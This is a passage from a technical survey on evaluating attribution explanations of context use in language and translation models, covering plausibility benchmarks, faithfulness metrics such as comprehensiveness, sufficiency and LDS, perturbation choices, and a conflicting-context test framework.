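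In the original test set of 1,000 examples, Sarti and colleagues found 38 with malformed tags and several in which the program had tagged the letters "it" inside another word, such as "hit". The cue could also be in the same sentence as the pronoun, in which case the model can get the pronoun right without any context. They kept only well-formed examples with a cue in an earlier sentence and checked these by hand. The remaining 250 examples make up SCAT+.

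Another 400 examples come from DiscEval-MT, which Bawden and colleagues wrote in 2018 to test translation systems. Half concern pronouns and similar words that have to agree with an earlier noun, and half concern word choice. For example, "Hand me that bow" becomes "Passe-moi cet arc" after a question about shooting, but "Passe-moi ce ruban" after an offer to help with gift wrapping. Because the examples come in pairs like this, Sarti and colleagues could automatically mark the words that differ as context-sensitive. Two bilingual annotators then marked the cues separately. Their choices overlapped by 97% for pronouns and 90% for word choice, which Sarti and colleagues attributed to the sentences being simple.

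The labels for context-sensitive words belong to reference translations, whereas PECoRe analyses the model's own output. Sarti and colleagues therefore used an alignment program to match words between the two translations and copied the labels across. This method is only approximate. For instance, if the reference has "elle" and the model wrote "il", the label can be copied to "il".

### The models and their training

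The three translation models (OpusMT Small, OpusMT Large and mBART-50) were fine-tuned first on 242,000 English–French examples from a 2017 translation competition, then on 11,000 examples from the training portion of SCAT. They had therefore been trained on exactly the pronouns that SCAT+ tests. Each model had one version that received only the English context and another that also used its French translation. The main results are for the version that used both.

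Fine-tuning raised OpusMT Large's accuracy from 16% to 83% on SCAT+, from 41% to 68% on the DiscEval-MT pronouns, and from 31% to 38% on word choice. A translation counts as correct if it contains the annotated word, so a good synonym counts as a mistake.

### Macro F1

OpusMT Large translated one SCAT+ sentence as "Et il est impuissant sans vous." ("And it is powerless without you."), where "it" refers to a demon from the preceding lines. The translation has seven tokens, including the full stop, and the annotated word is "il". Suppose a detection method labels both "il" and "vous".

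Precision is the proportion of labelled tokens that are also in the annotation, here 1 out of 2. Recall is the proportion of annotated tokens that the method labelled, here 1 out of 1. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67.$$

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for labelled and unlabelled tokens. The method correctly left five tokens unlabelled and made no mistakes among them, so the precision for unlabelled tokens is 1. The annotation has six unlabelled tokens, so the recall is 5/6 and the F1 score is 0.91. The macro F1 is $(0.67 + 0.91)/2 \approx 0.79$.

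A method that labels nothing would agree with the annotation on six of the seven tokens, or 86%. Its macro F1 would be only 0.46, because it scores zero on the annotated word. The gap between accuracy and macro F1 is larger for cues. In a context of 100 tokens with two cues, a method that labels nothing is 98% accurate but has a macro F1 of 0.49.

Sarti and colleagues calculated macro F1 separately for each example. They also reported the area under the precision–recall curve, which covers all thresholds and so doesn't depend on the selector. Their baseline labels tokens at random, using each label as often as it occurs in the annotations.

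### Translations that did not need the context

French translation systems tend to default to "il" when they have no information about gender, so the model might have written "il" in the sentence about the demon without using the earlier lines. If so, an accurate detection method would leave "il" unlabelled, which would lower its F1 score.

To find such cases, Sarti and colleagues translated every example again without the context. The results for OpusMT Large were:

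| Share of all translations | SCAT+ | DiscEval-MT, pronouns | DiscEval-MT, word choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with the context | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Correct only with the context | 58% | 31% | 10% |
| Correct with or without it | 25% | 37% | 28% |

On word choice, the model would have given nearly three quarters of its correct answers anyway. These answers tend to match the model's defaults, such as the masculine pronoun or the most frequent sense of a word. The other models show the same pattern. The proportion correct only with the context was 59%, 24% and 7% for OpusMT Small, and 55%, about 30% and 7% for mBART-50. (The paper gives both 32% and 29% for mBART-50 on the DiscEval-MT pronouns.)

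Accuracy alone does not show how much a model relies on context. The OpusMT Large version given only English context was also right on 83% of SCAT+, but it needed the context for only 41% of the examples, compared with 58% for the version given context in both languages.

Sarti and colleagues therefore report detection results both for the full sets and for the translations that were correct only with the context. This filter is necessary, but it removes every wrong translation, including those that the context made wrong, and an explanation method has to work on mistakes too. It also makes detection easier, because it selects examples by much the same comparison that detection makes, between the model's output with and without context. If "elle" disappears when the context is removed, its probability has almost certainly fallen, so the harder part of the filtered test is to avoid labelling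 the other words.

The filtered sets are also small. OpusMT Large has 145 filtered translations for SCAT+. For DiscEval-MT, which has 200 examples in each half, it has 62 for pronouns and only 20 for word choice.

### Results for detection

Sarti and colleagues present the F1 scores as box plots without a table of values, so the rankings are more reliable than any number read off the plots. On the filtered sets, the likelihood ratio and P-CXMI, which use only the probability of the generated token, agreed well with the annotations for all models. KL divergence did as well or better, while relative context saliency did poorly.

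On the full sets, the likelihood ratio and P-CXMI did worse, especially on word choice. Sarti and colleagues note that the models' training included less of this problem. Only 10% of OpusMT Large's word-choice translations were correct because of the context, so the low agreement may be due more to the model than to the metrics, which cannot detect a dependence that doesn't exist.

### Results for tracing

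To test tracing separately, Sarti and colleagues first skipped detection and started from the annotated context-sensitive words. Gradients identified cues most reliably, whether the target was the probability difference or the KL divergence. But every method's agreement with the annotations varied widely from one example to the next, so a good average is weak evidence that a particular explanation is plausible.

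All the methods found the annotated cues more easily in the models that received only English context. Sarti and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models use long contexts less well. A simpler reason may be that a context in two languages contains more tokens that a method can wrongly mark as cues.

They then ran both steps together, using KL divergence to choose the words to trace. Agreement fell, and it fell more on the two pronoun sets than on word choice. Some loss is inevitable because errors in detection carry over to tracing. If detection misses "elles", the tracing step never looks for its cues, and if detection adds "vous", the cues for "vous" may count as errors. But the pronoun sets were also the ones that most resembled the models' training data, so testing tracing on annotated words had overstated the method's performance most on text similar to that data.

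### Why pre-selected words overstate plausibility

Benchmark designers pick words that have a clear cue in the context, so every test case has a convincing explanation. This leaves out cases where the model uses the context in a way nobody would defend, such as when mBART-50 copied a curved apostrophe from earlier sentences or wrote a rugby score like a clock time. A tracing method can therefore do well on the benchmark even if most of the model's context use looks strange.

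Tests of the models themselves often have the same restriction. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) uses contrastive test sets, in which a model scores several translations that differ in a single word and passes if it gives the correct one the highest probability. For some phenomena, the researchers made the wrong versions by substituting another word from the same test category, without ensuring that it fitted the sentence grammatically. A model may be able to reject an ungrammatical word without using the context.

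Passing such a test also doesn't guarantee good translations. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier finding that contrastive scores don't necessarily correlate with translation quality, so it also has its models write translations.

Pre-selected words are still useful for testing whether a model uses context at all. *Beyond the Sentence* (2025), a survey of translation with large language models, describes a 2024 study in which Mohammed and Niculae replaced the correct context with altered or random text. The effects were more visible on contrastive pronoun tests. We should expect this if only a few words in a text depend on earlier sentences, because those words then have little effect on a score for the whole translation.

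### What low agreement can mean

The song example shows why a low score is hard to interpret. Its French context contains "chanson", then "ce chant", a masculine word for a song, and then "Elle me hante" ("It haunts me"). If the annotators had marked only "chanson" as the cue for "elle" in the next line, a heat-map that marked only the earlier "Elle" would score low.

The heat-map may be wrong about the model, or it may be right and the model copied the last pronoun without connecting it to the song. Copying would give the correct answer here but a wrong one whenever the last "elle" referred to something else. The annotation may also have been too narrow, since "Elle" refers to the song and a French reader could reasonably use it as a cue.

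Changing "Elle me hante" to "Il me hante" would help test the first possibility. If the model then wrote "il" in the next line, the heat-map had identified a real influence. But the experiment would not show whether people accept "Elle" as a good reason.

When Sarti and colleagues examined the apparent errors in detection, they found several words that did depend on the context but had not been annotated. One was "vous", the formal French "you", in the sentence about the demon. The model had used the formal form in the preceding lines. In another example, it wrote the informal "toi" for a similar reason. SCAT+ covers only the gender of pronouns, so both words counted as mistakes.

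Sarti and colleagues conclude that their detection scores are a lower bound on plausibility. This is reasonable for the errors they describe, since a correct label is scored as wrong when its annotation is missing. But agreement could still be lower on ordinary text, where the dependencies are more varied and the models have had less relevant training.

Agreement can also be low because the context contains more cues than the model needs. If annotators mark three words that each reveal the gender of a noun, and the model relies on only one of them, an accurate explanation has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so its F1 score for cues is only 0.5. SCAT+ is more prone to this than DiscEval-MT because its natural dialogue often contains several cues.

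The choice of annotators also matters. Sarti's 2026 thesis summary covers a related task, detecting translation errors without training on labelled examples. Across 12 translation directions, annotators' subjective judgements substantially affected which metrics came out best. The 97% overlap suggests that annotators disagree less about cues in simple handwritten sentences, but a ranking of methods on ordinary text could depend on who annotated it.

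### Why high agreement does not show faithfulness

The annotators marked cues by reading the text, so their labels don't depend on the model. A program that marked the noun each pronoun refers to as the cue could score very well on SCAT+ without running the translation model. It would give the same explanations for a model that relied on the noun and for one that ignored the context and always wrote "elle".

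In PECoRe's own results, the models with only English context agreed better with the annotated cues. Yet in eight of the nine comparisons (three models on three sets), a smaller share of their translations was correct only because of the context. The exception was OpusMT Small on the DiscEval-MT pronouns, with 28% against 24%. Higher plausibility therefore usually came with less evidence of reliance on the context. The shorter context may explain part of the higher agreement, which is another reason not to read an F1 score as a measure of what the model did.

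Agreement with human annotations is better evidence when the method could easily have picked other tokens. If a gradient method has no access to the annotations and still picks two annotated cues out of a hundred tokens, it has probably detected something about the model, because this would rarely happen by chance.

### Whether the expected words account for the model's behaviour

*Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, March 2026) tests models against human expectations without using attribution scores. It compares pairs of texts that differ in a few pivotal words, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". If a model prefers the first for the right reason, its predictions should differ mainly on "herself" and "himself".

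They measured this with perplexity, which is high when a text surprises the model. For a text of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right).$$

The perplexity of a single token is $1/p$, so a token with a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10. Suppose "herself" has a perplexity of 2 and "himself" has 10, while the full stop has a perplexity of 2 after "herself" and 4 after "himself". The pivotal words then account for 8 of the total difference of 10, or 80%.

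The main test put both sentences of a pair into a prompt that labelled each one, for example as ambiguous or unambiguous. A second prompt swapped the sentences, making the labels false. A model was correct if it gave the true prompt a higher probability. Prins and colleagues tested the base versions of Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 0.3 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The tasks covered reflexive pronouns, verbs that need a living subject or agent, ambiguity and stereotypes. A control task used pairs of nonsense-word strings, with a single real word in one string of each pair.

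In the control task, the real word accounted for most of the difference, as expected. In the other tasks, accuracy did not correlate with the share that the pivotal words explained. The models did well on reflexive pronouns and ambiguity even though the difference was not concentrated on those words as expected. A second measure subtracts a typical token's share and accounts for whether the pivotal words favoured the correct answer. By this measure, the pivotal words explained at most half of the difference for reflexive pronouns, living agents and stereotypes. They fully explained it for some of the ambiguous sentences, although the abstract states that they "never fully explain" the shifts.

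Prins and colleagues conclude that the models rely on cues other than the expected ones. They may be right, but a share below 100% is weak evidence for this, because a pivotal word also changes the model's predictions for what follows it. After "Amanda was respected by some picture", a model may assign a high probability to a word such as "editors" and a low one to a full stop. Some of the difference that "picture" caused is then attributed to the full stop. Prins and colleagues report full stops separately for a similar reason, and these did contribute, most consistently in the stereotype task.

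The pivotal words also come from the design of the benchmarks rather than from people marking cues in a context. For stereotypes, Prins and colleagues accept that the model may be right to judge the sentence as a whole, in which case there is no reason to expect one word to explain the result.

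## Checking faithfulness by perturbing the input

Changing the words an explanation marks can provide evidence that the model used them, which agreement with annotators cannot show. If a model wrote "Berlin" because of one sentence in a document, removing that sentence should make "Berlin" less probable, and removing everything else should leave it probable. The standard faithfulness tests measure these two effects.

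### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, released seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. They also defined two faithfulness scores that make no use of those human labels:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = P(y \mid x, C) - P(y \mid x, C \setminus h)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = P(y \mid x, C) - P(y \mid x, h)$$

Here $y$ is the model's answer, $x$ the question, $C$ the context and $h$ the highlighted part of it. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.90 with the full context, 0.30 without the highlighted text and 0.85 with only the highlighted text. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05.

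A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means that the model needed the highlighted text. A low sufficiency score is also good because it means that this text was nearly enough by itself. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a more sufficient highlight gets a lower score. Some papers reverse the scale. For example, *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), which compares explanations written in different languages, marks higher sufficiency as better in its tables.

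The two scores are most informative together.

| | Low sufficiency score | High sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| High comprehensiveness | The highlight contains what the model needed | The highlight contains only part of what the model needed |
| Low comprehensiveness | The model could also get the answer elsewhere, from another passage or from parametric knowledge | The highlight misses what the model used |

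Parametric knowledge makes a low sufficiency score easy to get. If a model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.99 with a document and 0.90 without it, a highlighted sentence about the weather will probably leave the answer at 0.90. Its sufficiency score is 0.09, which looks good. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, correct for this by measuring how much of the gap between the empty input and the full input the highlight restores:

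$$\frac{P(y \mid x, h) - P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x, C) - P(y \mid x)}$$

The sentence about the weather now scores 0, and one that restored the full 0.99 would score 1. The correction becomes unstable when the context makes almost no difference, because the denominator is then close to zero.

The length of the highlight also affects the scores. An explanation that marks the entire context gets a perfect sufficiency score of 0 but doesn't show which parts the model relied on. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also averaged each score across highlights containing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

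### Top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score

DeYoung and colleagues designed their scores for classifiers, which choose among a few labels. A generated response is harder to score this way because its probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. If a response has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, its probability is about 0.00003. Even if removing a passage lowers every token's probability to 0.8, the response's probability falls by only about 0.00003.

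Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoid this by using logarithms. Their top-$k$ log-probability drop removes the $k$ parts of the context with the highest attribution scores, written $S_k$:

$$\text{Top-}k\text{-drop} = \log P(y \mid x, C) - \log P(y \mid x, C \setminus S_k)$$

A larger drop in log-probability is better. The drop is $100 \times \ln(0.9/0.8) \approx 11.8$ for the long response and $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ for the fall from 0.90 to 0.30.

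This measure looks only at the top of the ranking. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which researchers first used to trace predictions to training data, tests all the attribution scores. It removes random sets of sentences, predicts the result of each removal by adding up the scores of the sentences that remain, and compares the predictions with what happens. Suppose a method gives three sentences scores of 3, 1 and 0:

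| Sentences kept | Predicted effect | Actual probability of the response |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 0 | 0.10 |
| Second and third | 1 | 0.75 |
| First | 3 | 0.70 |
| First and second | 4 | 0.90 |

LDS is the Spearman (rank) correlation between the last two columns. The method ranked two neighbouring cases in the wrong order, so it scores 0.8, where a perfect ranking would score 1. A real test uses many more removals.

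The LDS depends only on order, so multiplying every attribution score by a thousand doesn't change it. A low LDS can mean that the attribution scores are wrong or that the context hardly affects the response. In the second case, the actual probabilities differ only by small fluctuations that no method could predict. Reporting how far the probability falls when the whole context is removed helps distinguish the two cases.

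### Inputs unlike anything in training

If we keep only two highlighted words of "a gorgeous witty seductive movie", the input becomes "gorgeous seductive". Training data contains little text like this, so the model's confidence may change because the input is odd rather than because evidence is missing. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) is a standard reference for this objection. The objection applies most strongly to sufficiency tests, which usually delete most of the input. Removing whole sentences from a document causes less of a problem than removing scattered words, because the remaining sentences are still grammatical.

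One remedy is to train the model on inputs with parts missing. Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019 to remove the marked features and retrain the model. But retraining produces a different model, whose behavior doesn't explain why the deployed one gave its answer. F-Fidelity, a method from 2025, fine-tunes the model on perturbed inputs, and Basu and Chakraborty object to it on the same grounds. A developer could instead include gaps in the original training, though few outsiders can arrange this. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats masking as a valid test only if the model was trained on masked contexts.

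Other researchers soften the removal. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) describes a version that keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its attribution score and otherwise sets it to zero. The test then measures how much the whole next-token distribution changes.

Huang and Chan found that this favours methods with high scores. Suppose one method gives three tokens scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another gives them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The rankings are identical, but the test keeps 80% of the text for the first method and 20% for the second. To correct this, they raise all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that their average reaches a fixed target. For a target of 50%, the power is about 3.3 for the first method and 0.42 for the second.

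They applied the corrected test to Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Their own gradient-based method did well on the corrected comprehensiveness measure, while no method dominated on the corrected sufficiency measure. The correction makes the comparison fairer but doesn't fully answer the original objection. A row of zeros is not the embedding of any word, so the model still receives an input that never appeared in training.

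A simpler approach is to accept that deleting words damages the input and to measure the effect of that damage. Basu and Chakraborty compare each highlight with 50 random highlights of the same length and report its win rate, the share of random highlights it beats. If deleting any 20% of the words would confuse the model equally, the win rate will be near 50% even when the raw score is good.

Comparing the highlighted steps with random selections can reverse the verdict on an explanation. Basu and Chakraborty scored the reasoning steps of ten large models on six tasks, using both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, giving 120 cases. They counted a raw score above 0.5 as favourable, and likewise a win rate (the share of random selections that the highlighted steps beat) above 55%. The two criteria disagreed in 53 cases, and in 49 of these only the raw score was favourable. For a 70-billion-parameter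 Llama model on a test of common sense, comprehensiveness was 0.95 because removing almost anything ruined the answer, but the highlighted steps beat only 19% of the random selections.

### Ways to remove text

Cohen-Wang and colleagues call deleting text a design choice and mention replacing it with a placeholder as an alternative. The two methods rest on different assumptions about what it means for a piece of text to be absent.

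| What the test does | What it assumes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the text | The model treats the rest as a normal text that lacks this information | The rest may be ungrammatical or change its meaning |
| Inserts padding or placeholder tokens | The model reads them as "no information" | The model may never have seen them in this position |
| Inserts unrelated text of the same length | The new text is neutral about the answer | It may support one of the possible answers by accident |
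| Inserts a similar passage that states something else | The new statement is the right alternative to compare with | The result mixes the loss of the old statement with the influence of the new one |

The last option, changing what the sentence says, keeps the input natural but measures something different from removing the sentence. Suppose "Berlin" has a probability of 0.99 with the original document, 0.90 without the relevant sentence, and 0.20 when that sentence names Hamburg instead. Removing the sentence lowers the probability by only 0.09, while changing it lowers the probability by 0.79. The larger drop shows that the model would have followed the document if its content had been different, which may be what a user wants to know, but it doesn't show that the model needed the document to answer "Berlin".

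Padding works badly for models that generate text from left to right. In a small test of GPT-2 on 100 film-review sentences, Basu and Chakraborty measured a win rate for attention-based highlights of 59.8% under deletion and 13.4% under padding. They attribute the difference to degenerate outputs. They also count ties as losses, which may explain part of the drop if padding makes every output nearly the same.

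Their main experiment compared deletion with unrelated text from other examples in the dataset, after filtering out words that give away the answer. It covered seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, and four English classification datasets. Each highlight was the top 20% of tokens.

In "a gorgeous witty seductive movie", the highlighted words "gorgeous" and "seductive" restored 79% of the prediction and beat 92% of random highlights when the other words were deleted. When the other words were replaced with unrelated ones, the same highlight restored 39% and beat 68%. In five of 28 combinations of model and dataset, the choice between deletion and replacement determined whether the win rate of attention-based highlights was above 55%. The difference was largest for Llama 3.2 on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another,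 where the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. For Qwen 2.5 on the same dataset, both were about 77%. Neither method is consistently stricter, since replacement gave higher win rates than deletion for most models on long film reviews.

Under deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method had win rates below 50%, and 14 of the 18 involved gradients. Basu and Chakraborty describe these explanations as worse than random. That clearly fits the one with the lowest win rate, 29.5%, but it is too strong for about half of them, which had win rates between 45% and 50%, close to what random highlights would achieve.

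Researchers can also choose the replacement by experiment. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) worked with models that read scanned documents. They replaced a random 10%, 25%, 40% or 80% of the input with each candidate filler and measured how well the model still did its task. This gives some idea of how much the filler itself harms performance, regardless of which parts of the input an explanation has marked.

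### No true explanation to compare with

Researchers normally validate a test on cases with known answers. For a faithfulness test, that would require a correct explanation of what the model did, which nobody has. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that human labels cannot replace it.

One reply is to test a narrower claim. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a highlight is ambiguous. It may mean that the prediction depended on the marked words, or that those words are enough to support it. Once we choose the first meaning, we can check it by removing the words, without knowing anything else about how the model works. But a high comprehensiveness score then supports only that claim. It doesn't show how the words affected the answer, or whether the model understood them.

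Basu and Chakraborty tried to validate their test on cases where they thought the outcome was clear. In four of these, the gradient method had marked words like "a" instead of adjectives like "gorgeous", and the win rate was 0% with both kinds of removal. This is reassuring, but a human reader judged that "a" must be wrong, so the validation rests on plausibility. Their examples of faithful explanations are even weaker evidence, because the main reason to think them faithful is that they did well on the same test. A better approach is to construct inputs for which the source of the answer is known in advance.

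### Tests that favour their own method

Removal tests can favour attribution methods that also work by removal. Other methods can match leave-one-out on the top-1 drop but not exceed it, because leave-one-out scores each sentence by exactly the drop that the test measures when that sentence is removed.

ContextCite has a similar advantage on LDS, because it fits its linear model to random removals. LDS checks whether a sum of scores predicts the results of new random removals, which is the usual way to test such a model. A least-squares fit has the highest ordinary correlation with its target of any weighted sum. ContextCite's target is the logit of the response's probability, which puts the removals in the same order as the probability itself. This doesn't guarantee the highest LDS, because LDS correlates ranks, ContextCite penalises large weights, and a small number of removals leaves some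 error. But with enough removals, ContextCite should come close to the best LDS that any set of scores can achieve.

The advantage may disappear when the test changes slightly. Shanklin and colleagues use an invented model with four input features to prove that faithfulness measures can conflict. The table shows their three explanations, rescaled so that the full input has a probability of 1.

| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
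|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in the model's output that the scores predict and the actual change, measured here by removing one feature at a time. The scores in the first row are the leave-one-out scores, so their infidelity is 0 by construction. They also give the best result when the test removes a single feature, but they rank last both when it removes the top two features and when it keeps only those two.

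Removal tests are still useful despite this circularity. Leave-one-out directly measures what would happen without a passage, so it deserves its high score if that is what a user wants to know. But the score is not independent evidence of faithfulness, and a gradient method that scores lower is not necessarily less faithful in general. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) shows how reliance on these scores can perpetuate itself. It studies how shrinking a model affects its explanations, using the attribution methods LIME and Kernel SHAP partly because such methods tend to do well on faithfulness tests. Both methods fit a simple model to the results of perturbing the input, and the paper then evaluates the explanations with tests that also perturb it, by removing or keeping the top-ranked tokens.

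### How far the tests agree

If different faithfulness tests measured one property, an improvement on one should carry over to the others. Sun tested this in 2026 for chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes out before its answer. In an experiment called FaithMATE, Sun trained models to do better on one test and then applied others. Some tests edit the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes, while others make the model unlearn the knowledge behind a reasoning step. The two kinds were related, but not symmetrically, and gains did not consistently transfer even between tests that edit the reasoning. Sun concludes that the tests capture different facets of faithfulness and should be used together.

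Another chapter of the thesis compares highlights made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases. The phrase pairs did best on most properties, but there was a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with human annotations. Basu and Chakraborty found no link between plausibility and faithfulness. With about 400 examples for each of three models, the correlation between a highlight's overlap with human labels and its win rate was below 0.04 in absolute value. The samples were too small to rule out a weak correlation of up to roughly 0.14.

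In October 2026, Saifullah and colleagues made the broadest comparison, running 13 attribution methods on four document-reading models and eight datasets. They scored the results with 17 quality measures and calculated how similarly the faithfulness measures ranked the methods. The rankings agreed strongly among sufficiency, two measures that remove features in order of importance, and two that correlate attribution scores with the effects of removal. Sensitivity-$n$, which also compares attribution scores with the effects of removing sets of features, produced rankings that had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with these. The rankings from infidelity and monotonicity did not agree with any of them.

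Infidelity's failure is surprising, because Shanklin and colleagues put it in the same family as one of the correlation measures that did agree. Both test whether attribution scores predict changes in the output. But Saifullah and colleagues' version of infidelity adds noise, while the other measures replace features with a fixed filler, so the type of perturbation may matter more than the idea behind the test. These models classify documents or locate answers in them, so the correlations may differ for models that generate text.

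*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) perturbed chain-of-thought reasoning in several languages and calculated the effect on the answer in three ways, varying nothing else. Every pair of measures correlated at 0.67 or higher. Changes in probability and in log-probability ranked the responses almost identically, with correlations of 0.92 to 1.00.

These results suggest that the formula matters less than how the experimenter perturbs the text. Scores that use the same perturbation often agree, but they also share its faults, so five that agree should not be counted as independent confirmations. When Basu and Chakraborty changed the perturbation and kept the formula, some conclusions reversed.

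### A procedure for testing a highlight

1. Decide what the highlight claims, and choose a perturbation that tests this claim. To find out whether the model needed a passage, delete the whole passage. To find out whether it would have followed a different statement, insert one. If the budget allows, use two kinds of removal and report both results. At least one test should differ from the operation that produced the attribution scores.

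2. Give random highlights of the same length the same test. If the highlight is a sentence, the random ones should be sentences too. With $M$ random highlights, of which $b$ do at least as well as the real one, the probability of such a result by chance is about $(b + 1)/(M + 1)$. A highlight that beats 46 of 50 has a value of 5/51, or about 0.10, so even a win rate of 92% is modest evidence for a single answer. The evidence becomes much stronger if the pattern holds over many answers. The price is about 50 times as much computation.

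3. Vary $k$. When Basu and Chakraborty tested GPT-2 on German text, gradients beat attention at the top 10% of tokens, with win rates of 54.5% and 47.2%. At the top 50%, attention won by 66.6% to 42.0%. A study that reported only one of these lengths would have recommended the wrong method for the other. The prompt can matter as much: on English film reviews, a shorter instruction lowered the win rate of GPT-2's attention highlights from 72.7% to 43.4%.

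4. Report comprehensiveness and sufficiency together, state which direction is good, and add the answer's probability with no context. For long responses, use the top-$k$ drop. If the method scores every part of the context, add LDS, since a method can find the most important sentence and still rank the others badly.

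## Checking explanations where the source of the answer is known

Sometimes we can tell from a model's answer where it came from. If a model normally places a football club's headquarters in Newport, but answers "Ankara" after reading a passage that names Ankara, it must have used the passage. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, October 2025, revised 2026) builds a test from such cases. It checks whether a highlight reveals that the model used the context, which of two passages it used, and which word it took the answer from.

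### One question in four set-ups

In the paper's main example, the model has to complete "Newport County A.F.C. is headquartered in". Without any context, it answers "Newport". Sun and colleagues then add one or two false passages.

| Set-up | First passage | Second passage | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | The club has its headquarters in Ankara | | "Ankara" came from the passage, "Newport" from memory |
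| Irrelevant | World Wrestling Entertainment has its headquarters in Santiago | | "Santiago" came from the passage, "Newport" from memory |
| Double-conflicting | The club has its headquarters in Ankara | The club has its base in Calgary | "Ankara" came from the first passage, "Calgary" from the second |
| Mixed | World Wrestling Entertainment has its headquarters in Santiago | The club has its headquarters in Ankara | "Santiago" came from the first passage, "Ankara" from the second |

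Even the irrelevant passage contains a possible answer, so whenever the model copies from the passage, a good highlight should mark a particular word. Sun and colleagues also repeated the two-passage tests with the passages in the opposite order.

To build the test, they first asked each model every question without context and recorded its answer. They kept only passages that contradicted this answer and dropped any that revealed it. They then ran the model with the passages and sorted the cases by the answer it gave. They compared answers from the context with answers from memory when there was one passage, and answers from the first passage with answers from the second when there were two.

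The questions came from four existing datasets. World Capital covers capital cities, CounterFact has five types of fact, ConflictQA has seven, and Fakepedia, whose passages are invented encyclopaedia paragraphs, has 45. Passages average 38 characters in World Capital, 45 in CounterFact, 593 in ConflictQA (counting only the conflicting passages) and 705 in Fakepedia. Sun and colleagues don't give the unit, but it must be characters, since "The capital of Afghanistan is Valletta" has 38 of them. The "long" contexts are therefore paragraphs of roughly 100 to 120 words.

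The five models were GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), Pythia-2.8B, Pythia-6.9B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B.

### Four ways to produce the highlight

Feature ablation is leave-one-out for single tokens. It replaces one token with the model's padding token and measures how far the answer's score falls:

$$\phi_i = f_a(x) - f_a(x_{i \to \text{pad}}),$$

where $f_a(x)$ is the raw score of answer $a$ before the model converts it into a probability. This takes one forward pass for every token in the input, so Sun and colleagues limited each test to 2,000 cases for the short datasets and 1,000 for the long ones.

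Integrated gradients starts from an input made entirely of padding and moves towards the real input in small steps. At each step it calculates the gradient of the answer's score, then it averages the gradients and multiplies by the total distance:

$$\phi_i = (e_i - b_i) \cdot \frac{g_i(1) + g_i(2) + \dots + g_i(m)}{m}.$$

Here $e_i$ is the token's embedding, $b_i$ is the padding embedding, $g_i(k)$ is the token's gradient at step $k$, and $m$ is the number of steps, which was 10. To see why the path helps, suppose a token's embedding is a single number, 0 for padding and 2 in the real input. The answer's score rises steadily from 0 to 3 as this number goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 3. The gradient at the real input is 0, so a plain gradient method would assign the token an importance of 0. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 3 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its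 average is 1.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives 3, the whole change in the score.

For the attention method, Sun and colleagues looked only at the last layer. They found the head that contributed most to the answer. Its attention weights when the model wrote the answer were the attribution scores.

MechLight is their own method. It also uses the attention weights of one head, but it searches every layer and chooses the head that most favours the given answer over its rival. Each head adds a vector $r$ to the model's running calculation, and the model later turns the total into a score for every token. MechLight estimates the head's own contribution to the scores of the given answer $a$ and the rival $b$, and subtracts:

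$$S = W_a \cdot r - W_b \cdot r,$$

where $W_a$ and $W_b$ are the vectors that the model uses to calculate the two tokens' scores. Suppose one head adds 3.0 to the score of "Ankara" and 2.8 to that of "Newport", while another adds 2.0 and 0.5. The first head does more for "Ankara", but it does nearly as much for "Newport". MechLight chooses the second, whose difference is 1.5 instead of 0.2.

This is the same idea as a contrastive gradient with a foil. Sun and colleagues adapted it from 2023 work by Yu and colleagues on how models recall facts. MechLight differs from the attention method both in using a rival and in the layers it searches, so comparing the two cannot show which change helped.

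### Measuring what a highlight reveals

Most of the measures use only the five highest-scoring tokens, because people tend to look at a few causes rather than a complete list. Tests with three and nine tokens gave similar results.

#### Rank margins

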